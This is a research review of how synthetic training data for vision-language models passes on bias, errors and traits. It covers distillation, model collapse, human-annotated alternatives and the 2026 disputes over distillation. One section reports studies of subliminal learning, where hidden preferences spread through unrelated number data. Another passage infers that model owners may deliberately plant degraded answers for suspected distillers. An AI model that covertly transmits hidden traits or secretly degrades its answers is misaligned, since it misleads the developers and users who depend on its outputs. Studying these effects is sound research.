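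Accuracy also differed widely between racial groups, which the averages don't show. For Black women, it rose from 20.3% with the model trained on web text to 36.9% with the one trained on BLIP-2 captions, still far below the latter's 87.2% for Black men. For East Asian faces, the model trained on web text was more accurate on men (81.3%, against 56.8% for women), while the one trained on BLIP-2 captions was more accurate on women (78.4%, against 64.0% for men).

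Nguyen and colleagues call this analysis preliminary and warn that generated captions carry the biases of the model that wrote them. The first two models may also have trained on different images, because each used the 30% of pairs whose text and image matched best, and web text and BLIP-2 captions don't necessarily match best on the same images. Even so, the gap shrank by three quarters, which suggests that generated text doesn't always make gender bias worse and that its effect depends partly on the text it replaces.

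### Generated images in place of real ones

The same question arises for generated images, which developers may unknowingly collect from the web. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested their effect by replacing 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and then all of the real training images with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator. They used the original captions as prompts and kept them in the training data, so only the images changed.

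They trained OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on nearly 2.8 million pairs from the web and averaged three runs at each level. The results went in different directions:

- The gap between age groups in how well the model finds the right image for a caption widened steadily as the share of generated images rose.
- The equivalent gap between men and women narrowed.
- The gap between people with lighter and darker skin stayed about the same.
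- Half of the 12 comparisons, which also covered ethnicity, had no clear trend.

The team also trained two captioning models on COCO. For one, ClipCap, LIC for skin tone rose from 1.1 with only real images to 3.1 with only generated ones. Most of the rise came between 80% and 100% generated images, where caption quality also dropped sharply. For the other, a standard transformer, LIC for skin tone was 2.2 both with only real images and with only generated ones.

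LIC for gender had no consistent trend in either model. In the transformer, it rose from 3.6 to 7.6 when the team replaced the first 20% of images, then fell to 2.2 by the end. Swings this large are a reason for caution about the LIC changes of about three points that Hirota and colleagues measured for ShareGPT4V and FuseCap.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for why the generated images did not consistently amplify bias. One is that the real images were already so unbalanced that biased replacements made little difference. COCO's validation set has 7,466 images of men and 3,314 of women, and 9,873 of people with lighter skin and 1,096 of people with darker skin. The other is that Stable Diffusion often blurred faces in groups, so the models could learn less from them about gender or age. If the blurring is why some gaps narrowed, a better image generator might remove that benefit.

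Some comparisons rest on very few examples. The web validation set has 2,231 images of White people but only 16 of Middle Eastern people, so one image changes the result for the second group by six points. The study also covers only one round of training, whereas biases could build up over several. Most importantly for instruction data, it kept the human-written text, so it doesn't test whether models inherit biases from generated answers.

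### Religion, caste and race in generated text

*BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025), a text-only study from India, compares generated text directly with its sources. The researchers used open language models to turn web documents into textbook passages, stories, blog posts and other kinds of text in ten Indian languages. They measured social bias in the Hindi portion with the Word Embedding Association Test.

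The test begins with a model that represents each word as a vector based on the words around it in a text. Researchers then compute how much closer a word such as "violent" is to one group's terms than to another's:

s(w) = mean similarity of w to terms for group A − mean similarity of w to terms for group B.

The effect size is the average of s over unfavourable words minus the average over favourable ones, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the words. Zero means the two averages are equal, and the paper treats values above about 1 as strong bias.

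With Islam as group A and Hinduism as group B, the effect size was 1.43 in the source documents and 1.14 in the textbook passages generated from them. The combined score of the ten unfavourable words fell from 0.90 to 0.46, with "extremist" falling from 0.22 to 0.12 and "terrorist" from 0.11 to 0.05. The combined score of the ten favourable words hardly changed, from −0.46 to −0.44. The generated text thus linked Islam less with violence than the source documents did, but still linked words such as "spiritual" and "respected" more closely with Hinduism than with Islam.

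The researchers made the same comparison for caste and race. For caste, all ten unfavourable words moved away from marginalised groups, including "beggar", which fell from 0.17 to 0.03. Some favourable words also moved away. "Capable" fell from 0.07 to −0.06, which put it closer to upper-caste surnames. A group can therefore lose favourable associations even as hostile language about it decreases.

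Part of the improvement may come from the kind of text. Textbook prose probably has fewer reports of violence than web pages do, whatever the language model's own biases. Elsewhere in the dataset, effect sizes varied with the style of the generated text. The effect size for religion reached 1.73 in how-to guides. For race, meaning associations with darker and fairer skin, it exceeded 1 in most styles and was highest in blog posts, at 1.51. For gender, it was highest in stories, at 1.58.

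The measurements also vary between samples. Manoj and colleagues report effect sizes for religion of 1.14, 1.30 and 1.34 in different samples of generated textbook passages, a spread of 0.2, compared with a fall of 0.29 from the source documents. They trained language models on the data but didn't test those models for social bias, so the lower scores apply only to the text.

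## Experiments on teachers, students and repeated generation

Besides correct answers, a student model can learn which wrong answers its teacher gives most often, how long the teacher's responses are and whether they reach a conclusion. In some experiments, the student has also picked up a preference that its training data never mentions. If the student then generates data for another model, these traits can change again in each round. Most of these experiments use open teachers, because researchers can read their probabilities and retrain them as often as they like.

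### A formula for inherited bias

*PCoreSet* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) derives how much of a teacher's bias reaches a student in a simple case. The students are image classifiers trained partly on human labels and partly on the predictions of a teacher such as CLIP. The teacher gives many different images nearly the same probabilities, so its predictions form clusters. One such cluster has centre μ and radius r.

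The student's loss gives weight λ to the human labels and 1 − λ to the teacher's probabilities. The mixture formula for planted errors applies here too. For an image with true label y and teacher prediction f, the loss is lowest when the student predicts λy + (1 − λ)f. The student's predictions therefore also form clusters, with

centre = λy + (1 − λ)μ and radius = (1 − λ)r + ε,

where ε is the largest distance between the student's prediction and this ideal.

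In an invented example, a teacher gives photographs of wolves in snow probabilities of about 0.7 for "dog", 0.2 for "wolf" and 0.1 for "fox". With λ = 0.5, the student's probabilities centre on 0.35 for "dog", 0.60 for "wolf" and 0.05 for "fox", so it answers correctly but keeps some of the teacher's bias towards "dog". With λ = 0.25, they centre on 0.525, 0.40 and 0.075, and the student answers "dog". The answer changes at λ = 1/3. If the teacher's cluster has a radius of 0.10 and ε is 0.02, the student's cluster at λ = 0.5 has a radius of 0.07.

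The result assumes that the student comes within ε of the ideal on every image. This is a strong assumption because most images in the study have no human label. For those images, the loss contains only the teacher's prediction, so the student has to infer the correction from the few labelled images. Kang and colleagues checked the formula with one labelled image per class. Students that also learned from the teacher were closer to the predicted centres than students trained only on labels. But the centres include the true label, so any student that became more accurate would also move closer to them.

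A dataset written entirely by a proprietary model corresponds to λ = 0, because the student trains on the teacher's answers without any human labels. The student also learns from finished answers instead of probabilities, so a teacher that always gives its most likely answer would label every wolf in the example a dog.

### Finished solutions or token-by-token feedback

A classifier gives one answer and stops, but a model that reasons in text can also fail to reach an answer. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Do As I Do, Not As I Say*, tested whether a student inherits this failure. The teacher was the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and the student the two-billion-parameter version. They compared two ways of training:

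- **Filtered solutions:** the teacher wrote one solution per question, and the student trained on those with the correct final answer.
- **Feedback:** this was on-policy distillation, which moved the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's on solutions that the student wrote.

The team used chart questions from ChartQA and geometry problems from Geometry3K. The teacher finished 99% of its ChartQA solutions but only 78% of its Geometry3K solutions within the limit of 1,536 tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 500 test questions, averaged over four training runs.

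| Training questions | ChartQA, filtered solutions | ChartQA, feedback | Geometry3K, filtered solutions | Geometry3K, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.3 | 81.1 | 42.3 | 40.4 |
| 300 | 79.9 | 82.6 | 42.0 | 41.9 |
| 900 | 80.8 | 82.3 | 48.1 | 40.2 |
| All (3,000 or 2,101) | 84.0 | 82.5 | 47.8 | 41.1 |

The two methods performed similarly on ChartQA. Feedback led by 2.7 points at 300 questions, but the lead fell to 1.1 points when the team shortened training on filtered solutions to a length that worked better. Using a teacher with 32 billion parameters did not improve the result at 300 questions, although that teacher was itself slightly more accurate.

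On Geometry3K, the student trained with feedback scored 7.9 points lower than the student trained on filtered solutions at 900 problems, mostly because of unfinished answers. On average, only the filtered-solutions student finished its answer on 95 of the 500 test problems, and only the feedback student did so on another 29. These two groups of problems account for 6.6 of the 7.9 points.

When the team raised the limit on answer length to 4,096 tokens, the number of unfinished answers fell from 120 to 50 for the students trained on filtered solutions, but only from 186 to 168 for those trained with feedback. The gap in accuracy between the two groups grew to 10.8 points.

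### What the filter removed

The teacher generated 2,101 geometry solutions for training, and the filter kept 1,163. Of the 938 it removed, 456 were unfinished and 482 had a wrong final answer. Yang and colleagues trained more students with weaker filters to find out which type of removal mattered. The trained students in the next table each used 900 problems.

| Training | Accuracy, % | Finished answers, % |
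|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 36.6 | 65 |
| Correct solutions only | 48.1 | 76 |
| All finished solutions, right or wrong | 47.3 | 74 |
| All solutions | 44.4 | 69 |
| Feedback | 40.2 | 63 |
| Correct solutions, then feedback | 42.2 | 62 |
| Teacher | 57.0 | 78 |

Removing only the unfinished solutions brought most of the benefit. About 29% of the remaining solutions ended in a wrong answer, yet accuracy was only 0.8 points lower than with correct solutions alone. The set with wrong answers included had 41% more examples, which may have offset some of their harm. Still, the result is useful because developers who don't know the correct answers can detect and discard unfinished solutions.

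The students also learned a new fault from the unfiltered data. The team had added an end marker to every solution, including those that broke off midway. After training on 300 unfiltered problems, students stopped without giving an answer on 14% of the test problems. Students trained on correct solutions almost never did this.

Filtering cannot explain the whole gap, because students trained on all solutions still scored 4.2 points higher than those trained with feedback. Feedback also undid earlier learning. One student finished 76% of its answers after training on correct solutions, but only 62% after further training with feedback.

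The best evidence that the teacher matters comes from comparing problems it could and could not finish. On the 391 test problems that the teacher finished, feedback training changed the student's completion rate little, from 73% to 75%. On the other 109, it lowered the rate from 35% to 20%. The student's lower completion rate on these 109 problems before feedback training suggests that they were harder, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why training made it worse.

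Yang and colleagues also had the teacher continue the student's unfinished answers. When it started 256 tokens into an answer, the teacher reached a conclusion in 34% of cases, compared with 90% for answers that the student had finished. When it started where the student had reached the length limit, it concluded in only 3%. The teacher also gave the end marker a probability below 0.001 at every position in the unfinished answers, so its feedback provided almost no example of how to stop. The researchers caution that they have not shown that this is the cause, which would require a teacher trained to recover from such states.

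Owners of proprietary models usually supply only finished text, so the filtered solutions more closely resemble instruction data from GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The student then learns from the teacher's own text rather than from the teacher's feedback on the student's mistakes. Such text, like the 1,200 long GPT-4V descriptions in the RLHF-V test, can pass on habits that a correctness check would miss.

### What repeated generation does to rare cases

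Some generated data comes from models that learned from generated data. When this continues for many rounds, the models can deteriorate, which is called model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes how common patterns become more frequent, rare ones disappear and the output becomes less varied.

Sampling alone can make rare words disappear over repeated generation. Suppose one caption in 1,000 mentions a unicycle, and each model learns from 1,000 captions generated by the previous one. Even if every model learns the word frequencies perfectly, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the first generated set mentions no unicycle, in which case no later model can learn the word from its data.

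Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, prove that a loop with only generated data always ends in total collapse, meaning that the model gives the same next word every time in a given context. Let S₀ be the probability that two words drawn from the original distribution are the same, and n the number of generated samples per round. After m rounds, the expected probability is

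Sₘ = 1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵐ (1 − S₀).

In the invented kitchen photographs, 70% of captions use "woman" and 30% use "man". Two random captions use the same word with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. With 100 samples per round, this probability rises to 0.62 after ten rounds and 0.85 after 100. Eventually every caption uses the same word. The chance that this word is "woman" is 70%, equal to its original share.

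Unlike always choosing the likeliest word, random sampling thus removes variety without favouring either word on average.

Keeping real data in the training mixture can prevent collapse. In Seddik and colleagues' second scenario, each model trains on the same N real samples and n new samples from the previous model. They derive a limit on the expected distance from the first model that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. They also trained a small language model on Shakespeare's text, then a series of successors on generated text. The successors drifted steadily away from the first model when trained without real data, but stayed close to it when the real text remained in the mixture.

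The safe amount of generated data is less clear. Seddik and colleagues prove that drift stays small when the amount of generated data is below a threshold, but not that exceeding the threshold causes collapse. Their conclusion that the amount of generated data should be exponentially smaller than the amount of real data goes beyond this proof, as does Xie and Hu's description of a cap beyond which models collapse. By Seddik and colleagues' formula, variety stays close to its original level even when generated samples far outnumber real ones, provided there are enough real ones. The theory also assumes that each model exactly reproduces the word frequencies in its data. Real models make other errors, which may push in the same direction every round.

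### Ten rounds of generated captions and images

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, tested loops in which models that connect images and text train on their own output. In one loop, BLIP-2 captioned a fixed set of COCO photographs, trained on its own captions and then captioned the photographs again. In another, Stable Diffusion generated images from a fixed set of COCO captions and trained on the results. Each loop used 1,000 samples, ran for ten rounds and updated all of the model's weights.

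They evaluated captions with BLEU-4, which counts word sequences shared with human captions, and images with FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images.

| Training over ten rounds | Captions, BLEU-4 (higher is better) | Images, FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| New data from the model itself in each round | 0.017 | 253.2 |
| Only data from the original model | 0.039 | 242.1 |
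| New data, with a frozen model of the other kind relabelling it | 0.032 | 223.1 |
| New data from both models, which train together | 0.009 | 312.5 |
| New data, mixed with data from a newer frozen model of the same kind | 0.071 | 194.2 |

In relabelling, a frozen captioning model writes new captions for the generated images, or a frozen image model produces new images for the generated captions. Relabelling improved both scores, though the difference for captions is within the reported uncertainty. Training the two models on each other's output gave the worst results. Hu and colleagues conclude that a frozen model trained on human data acts as an anchor.

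The second row shows how much of the damage comes from repetition. For images, generating new data in every round raised FID by only 11 points compared with reusing the original model's images. For captions, it lowered BLEU-4 by more than half, but both scores were very low. One reason for the low scores is that BLIP-2's original captions were much longer than COCO's, so training on them made the model's captions less like the human ones from the start.

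The images also became less varied and lost background details that their captions didn't mention, while the captions became more varied, with a larger vocabulary but worse grammar. A developer who checked only for shrinking variety would miss the decline in the captions. Some measures of how well captions matched their images improved for the first three to five rounds before falling.

The image loop also shifted the gender balance. When the researchers requested images of people in ten occupations without specifying gender, the share of women generally rose after ten rounds, even where women were already the large majority. The training captions contained no gendered words. The generated images had also become more saturated in colour. When the researchers reduced the saturation after each round, most occupations moved back towards their original gender balance, so an apparently harmless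 change in style can affect a social bias.

### Three generations of instructions

In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) studied a text-only loop in which the generator was not trained. They gave Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open language model, 50 instructions such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse". The model wrote five new instructions from each, then repeated this with its own output twice more, producing generations of 250, 1,250 and 6,250 instructions.

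The team started with three levels of bias and measured it in two ways. The embedding score is the share of instructions whose numerical representation is clearly closer to typical instructions associated with one gender than to those associated with the other. The rule-based score is the share of gendered instructions that pair an occupation with its stereotypical pronoun.

| Starting bias | Embedding score, start | Embedding score, third generation | Rule-based score, start | Rule-based score, third generation |
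|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.200 | 0.342 |
| Medium | 0.180 | 0.134 | 0.467 | 0.579 |
| High | 0.273 | 0.203 | 0.542 | 0.535 |

Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the bias moves towards a level characteristic of the model, between 0.11 and 0.13 on the embedding score. The low and medium groups fit this, but the high group was still at 0.203. The rule-based scores show no common level, and two of the three rose. The starting figures are also imprecise, since a score of 0.080 corresponds to four of the 50 instructions. The data show that bias need not grow in every round, but three generations are too few to establish where it would settle.

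The team also added a gender-swapped version of each gendered instruction, which lowered the average gap between a classifier's predicted probabilities for "male" and "female" from 0.207 to 0.018. Balanced data would produce much of this drop by itself, because the classifier is given both genders equally often. Without the swaps, the gap was largest for the least biased starting set (0.424) and smallest for the most biased (0.057), so it is doubtful that the measure captures stereotyping.

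### Using a generator once

A developer who buys one set of answers from GPT-4o performs only the first step of a repeated-generation loop. The student's errors don't return to the generator, and rare cases can be lost from the data only in that one round. The closest match to this situation in Hu and colleagues' study is the run that used only the original model's data.

Even one round of training on generated data can cause most of the harm when the error is systematic, as with the gender disparity that a captioning model learned from ShareGPT4V. More data from the same generator would still reflect that generator's preferences.

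Loops can also form without any one developer planning them. A student trained on ShareGPT4V is mostly two steps from GPT-4V, because most of the captions come from a captioning model that was itself trained on GPT-4V's output. If the student's output reaches the web, later models may be trained on it. Each developer then appears to be using a generator once, although the models form a chain.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

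When a student model inherits a trait from generated data, researchers can usually find that trait in the data, whether the data is used once or generation is repeated in a loop. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described an exception called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the design. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a student on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

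Cloud and colleagues explain this by shared initialization, meaning that teacher and student start from the same weights. Training the student on the teacher's output then tends to move its weights in the direction the teacher's had moved, whatever the output is about. They found no transfer between models with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this with tests between the open models OLMo and Qwen. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats, Qwen named cats in 1.2% of answers, compared with 2.0% before.

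*Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same limit for a skill. A student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, but only when teacher and student were the same Qwen model. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.8% before training and 9.5% after.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) later disputed the requirement, reporting transfer between language models that differed in initial weights, training texts, size and architecture. It used base models without chat training, which may partly explain the different result.

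Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The pretraining study found that LoRA was not necessary. In one of Nief and colleagues' runs, a Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 13% without it.

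Two studies from November 2026 test multimodal models. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) trained teachers to prefer pictures of one animal, such as pandas. Control teachers saw the same pictures but learned no preference. Both kinds of teacher then counted coloured shapes in images and wrote eight random numbers from a range that depended on the count. Students trained on 8,000 of these examples and then chose among pictures of six animals.

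The largest effect was for pandas in a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. The student of the teacher that preferred pandas chose pandas 40.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the control student. This was the highest of 48 results, each for a different combination of animal, model and way of generating numbers, so it probably overstates the typical effect. When the same teachers sampled their numbers instead of always choosing the most likely ones, the difference fell to 1.6 percentage points. For facial features such as beards and hats, a two-billion-parameter model showed differences of 1.3 to 3.5 points, some of which were compatible with no effect.

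In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers alone and tested whether this changed how they processed images. The teachers and students were all the same Qwen3-VL model, which also interprets prompts for the image generator Qwen-Image. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of unrelated images moved towards the teacher's favoured animal, colour, pattern, style or object. When the student of a teacher that favoured cats interpreted the prompt "My favorite cute creature.", the share of cat pictures rose by 8.9 percentage points. Colours and styles hardly changed in the generated pictures.

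Students of teachers that hated cats also produced more cat pictures, though the increase was smaller. The teachers therefore passed on mainly the topic, not their attitude to it.

In both studies, the teacher and student came from the same base model. An open student trained on GPT-4o's text usually has a different base model from GPT-4o, so these results don't show whether it would acquire such traits. To test this directly, researchers could give a proprietary teacher a known preference, have it generate answers about unrelated images, and train an open student from another model family on those answers.

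## How developers depend on proprietary generators, and the alternatives

The experiments on teachers and students mostly used open models, but developers who need training data have more often used proprietary generators, which they can't inspect or retrain. Some have instead paid people to describe images aloud or generated data with open models.

### Which models generated the datasets

In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) compared their models with four other families whose weights and training data were public. They classed three of them (xGen-MM, Cambrian-1 and LLaVA-OneVision) as distilled, meaning that a proprietary multimodal model had generated part of the training data. They left the fourth, LLaVA-1.5, out of this class because GPT-4 was given only text when it wrote many of the model's training conversations. In 2026, Clark and colleagues still described the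 large video and multi-image datasets as mostly distilled from proprietary models.

Some developers now generate instruction data with open models. *VISA* (Zeng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.5-27B, and *Instruction Mining From Images* (Kasoura, Damianos and colleagues, 2026) used the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Instruction Tuning for Romanian Vision–Language Models* (Dima, Smădu and Cercel, 2026) used LLaMA 3.3 to write questions and answers in Romanian. Others still use GPT-4o, for example in *UniData* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

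| Dataset | Generator | Size | Stated check by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proprietary generators** | | | |
| LLaVA (2023) | GPT-4 and ChatGPT, text only | 158,000 examples | None |
| LRV-Instruction (2023) | GPT-4, text only | Over 400,000 instructions | 500 examples |
| ShareGPT4V (2023) | GPT-4V, then a captioning model trained on its output | 100,000 captions, then 1.2 million | None |
| PixMo-Docs (2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini, text only | 2.3 million question-answer pairs | None |
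| Molmo2-AskModelAnything (2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, text only | 140,000 question-answer pairs | Every answer |
| UniDataset (2026) | GPT-4o | 20,000 dialogues | Topics and scenarios, not dialogues |
| **Open generators** | | | |
| RoFlickr30k-QA (2026) | LLaMA 3.3, text only | 32,000 question-answer pairs | Source captions and test questions |
| VISA (2026) | Qwen3.5-27B | 15,668 examples | A sample of the automatic judge's verdicts |
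| Kasoura and colleagues (2026) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10,000 examples | None |

People checked every answer in only one dataset in the table. In LRV-Instruction, they checked about 0.1% of the data. Complete checks are otherwise most common in small specialist datasets, such as the generated endoscopy reports. Developers who switched to an open generator have not had people check more of the data.

### What a closed generator hides

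When a generated dataset has a bias, researchers can compare the dataset with its source annotations. Hirota and colleagues did this to show that ShareGPT4V's uneven mentions of handbags did not come from COCO's human captions. Tracing the bias further would require examining GPT-4V's training data, which only OpenAI can do.

Outsiders also can't tell whether a proprietary generator has seen a benchmark's images. COCO's photographs and captions have been public for years. If GPT-4V trained on them, it may describe COCO images more accurately than images it hasn't seen, and an audit that used COCO would underestimate GPT-4V's usual error rate.

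Anyone can run an open-weight generator, read its probabilities and test it on new images, but its training data is often secret. Deitke and colleagues note that they cannot know what data Llama 3 or Pixtral was trained on, just as they cannot for models behind a paid service. Tracing a bias to its source in the training data requires a model whose data is public, such as OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI.

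Open weights do solve the problem of reproducibility. Tang and colleagues wanted to compare their pipeline with Self-Instruct, a 2022 method that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write instructions. GPT-3 was no longer available, so they substituted GPT-4 and could not test the original system. A published dataset remains usable after its generator is withdrawn, but nobody can extend it under the same conditions or regenerate it with one thing changed. For example, a fair test of how much seeing the images improved GPT-4V's output would require the 2023 version of GPT-4V.

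A generator can also change while keeping its name. Deitke and colleagues report that in November 2024, the public ranking Chatbot Arena listed three dated versions of GPT-4o for questions about images, with scores of 1,131, 1,213 and 1,256. The 125-point gap between the lowest and highest scores means that users would prefer the higher-rated version in about 67% of comparisons. If a paper names its generator only as "GPT-4o", readers therefore can't tell which of several noticeably different models generated the data.

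### Terms of use and the disputes of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict how their models' outputs can be used to train competing models. In 2026, the companies and the US government accused Chinese developers of breaking such rules on a far larger scale than the academic datasets.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is 160 times the number of descriptions that GPT-4V wrote for ShareGPT4V. Anthropic called distillation a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, but objected to competitors using it. It said the campaigns violated its terms of service and regional access restrictions.

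In September, three US agencies published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). It names the same three developers, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. The agencies allege that the companies have breached the owners' terms of use by extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

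Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. He adds that direct extraction may be fairly simple to block, but developers who buy conversations from third parties are harder to stop. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). By late October, Anthropic had attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. But the disclosures do not measure how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation, as EconoTimes notes in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

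The agencies say in the advisory that the accused companies run quality checks to detect defensive countermeasures. This suggests that model owners may deliberately degrade answers they expect to become training data. If so, text from a proprietary model could contain errors planted without the buyer's knowledge, and honest users whom the owner wrongly suspects would receive them too.

### Spoken captions

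The best-documented alternative is PixMo, a collection of datasets that the Allen Institute for AI used to train its Molmo models. Its largest human-made dataset contains detailed captions for 712,000 images. Deitke and colleagues found that people who type captions mention only a few prominent things, and they worried that annotators would paste in text from a proprietary model. So they asked annotators to describe each image aloud for at least 60 seconds, later 90, guided by seven questions about such things as the objects and their number, the background and any visible text. The recordings also served as proof that a person had produced the descriptions.

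Software transcribed the speech, and a text-only language model turned the transcripts into a caption. The captions average 196 words, compared with 11 for COCO's. The language model could still introduce errors, but it worked from a person's description of the image.

The team also had GPT-4o caption the same 712,000 images and trained an otherwise identical seven-billion-parameter model on those captions. This is one of the few direct comparisons of human and proprietary data on the same images. The caption score combines precision (the share of the model's statements that are consistent with human descriptions) and recall (the share of the human descriptions' content that the model covers).

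| Detailed captions in training | Caption score | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Human speech, 712,000 images | 54.1 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o, same images | 52.9 | 77.5 |
| Human speech, 178,000 images | 51.6 | 76.3 |
| ShareGPT4V and its GPT-4o successor, 158,000 images | 36.3 | 74.9 |
| None | – | 74.9 |

Human and GPT-4o captions were about equally useful. The model trained on human speech had a slightly higher caption score, perhaps because the test's reference descriptions were also spoken. When people compared the two models' answers and had a preference, they chose the model trained on GPT-4o captions 55% of the time. This could be chance, since the study used only 500 questions per pair of models and ties were common.

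The choice of images seems to have mattered more than who described them. With a similar number of images, the ShareGPT captions helped less than the spoken ones, and they gave no improvement on the 11 benchmarks over using no detailed captions. Deitke and colleagues credit the greater variety of their images and improvements in GPT-4o.

PixMo shows that developers can match GPT-4o's captions without using GPT-4o, and then know where the descriptions came from. The comparison does not show that human captions reduced errors, because a single combined score can't distinguish fewer false statements from greater coverage of the image, and the team did not run a separate hallucination test on the two models. GPT-4o also did the scoring, so the evaluation still depended on a proprietary model. In Yanuka and colleagues' study, one student model made more false statements when trained on human captions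 than when trained on Gemini's.

### Proprietary text in the alternatives

PixMo includes text generated by proprietary models. For PixMo-Docs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote programs that draw charts, tables, diagrams and documents, and GPT-4o-mini wrote questions and answers based on the code. Deitke and colleagues say they used no other multimodal models to create PixMo, which is true in the sense that neither model received an image.

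The detailed captions contributed most to the benchmark results, but among the fine-tuning datasets that the team removed one at a time, PixMo-Docs caused the largest drop in the average, from 76.9 to 75.8. Removing the pointing data caused the next largest drop, to 76.2. The PixMo-Docs questions have a reliable basis because the code contains the exact numbers in a chart, but the choice of topics, layouts and questions reflects the tendencies of two closed models.

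The successor, Molmo2, has a similar exception. Clark and colleagues state that they built all their data without distilling from proprietary models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the answers to their annotators' video questions. It worked from captions generated by an early version of Molmo2, so a draft could contain the captioner's errors as well as Claude's additions. Annotators reviewed every answer, a stronger safeguard than most generated datasets have. However, a reviewer who corrects a false statement may still leave Claude's choice of details and phrasing in place.

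### Skills that proprietary models lacked

A student model can't learn a task from a teacher model's answers if the teacher gets that task wrong. Clock reading is the clearest example. Deitke and colleagues rendered 826,000 images of watches with known times and trained Molmo on them. They then tested several models on clocks in photographs and a film, which looked very different from the rendered watches.

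| Model | Times read correctly, % |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 72 billion parameters | 5.7 |
| Molmo, 7 billion parameters | 68.2 |
| Specialized clock-reading model | 78.9 |

In this case, the alternative clearly lowered measured error instead of only changing its source. GPT-4o would have mislabelled nearly all the clocks, but a program that draws them can label each one correctly because it sets the hands to a given time. The method works only where a program can produce both the image and the answer.

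The case for counting is less certain. Annotators paired 2.3 million questions and phrases with points on the objects they refer to, and Molmo learned to point at each object before giving a total. In a test with models trained only on pointing and counting data, pointing first raised accuracy from 80.2% to 86.3% on the team's own counting benchmark, but only raised it from 87.9% to 89.4% on an outside benchmark. The annotators also recorded about 359,000 phrases for things that were not in the image. These examples should reduce the tendency to answer "yes", though the paper gives no separate result for absent objects.

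### How the resulting models compare

The largest Molmo model averaged 81.2 on the 11 benchmarks, compared with 78.5 for GPT-4o. One of the 11 is the Molmo team's own counting benchmark, and the team produced its training and test questions by the same process. Without that benchmark, Molmo averages 80.8 and GPT-4o averages 80.4.

Leaving out proprietary models weakened Molmo's reasoning. On MathVista, the seven-billion-parameter Molmo scored 51.6, while LLaVA-OneVision, a distilled model of about the same size, scored 63.2. Deitke and colleagues suspect that their data has too little advanced reasoning. This fits the HoneyBee experiments, in which training on generated step-by-step solutions improved mathematical ability. Collecting hundreds of thousands of such solutions from people would be much slower than collecting spoken descriptions of photographs, which take about a minute each.

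The eight-billion-parameter Molmo2 averaged 63.1 on 15 video measures in early 2026, ahead of 59.5 for the similarly sized Qwen3-VL. Its lead falls to 2.4 points without the two tests its developers built. On long videos it scores about the same as Qwen3-VL, which Clark and colleagues attribute to a shortage of open training data for videos longer than ten minutes. Neither paper reports results on the hallucination benchmarks CHAIR or POPE, so they show that models trained without image descriptions from closed models can be competitive, but not that they hallucinate less.

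### Open generators

An open generator lets others repeat the work, but it can hallucinate just as a closed one can. Dima and colleagues gave LLaMA 3.3 only text, and argue that this avoids hallucinations about the image. The errors in LLaVA's text-only data are evidence against this. Their source text is better than most, because native speakers proofread the translated captions. They also report fewer hallucinations on ordinary Romanian questions after training. But they compare the trained models with the untrained ones, so the result shows that Romanian data is useful but doesn't show that an open generator is better than a closed one.

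Kasoura and colleagues had the generator write both the questions and the answers. They gave Qwen2.5-VL an image and the opening of a user's message. The model completed the message with a question, then answered it. A second model, based on DeBERTa, scored the results, and the team kept the 10,000 with the highest scores. Because the scoring model reads only text, it can rate a clear answer above a muddled one but can't detect when an answer mentions a dog that isn't in the image.

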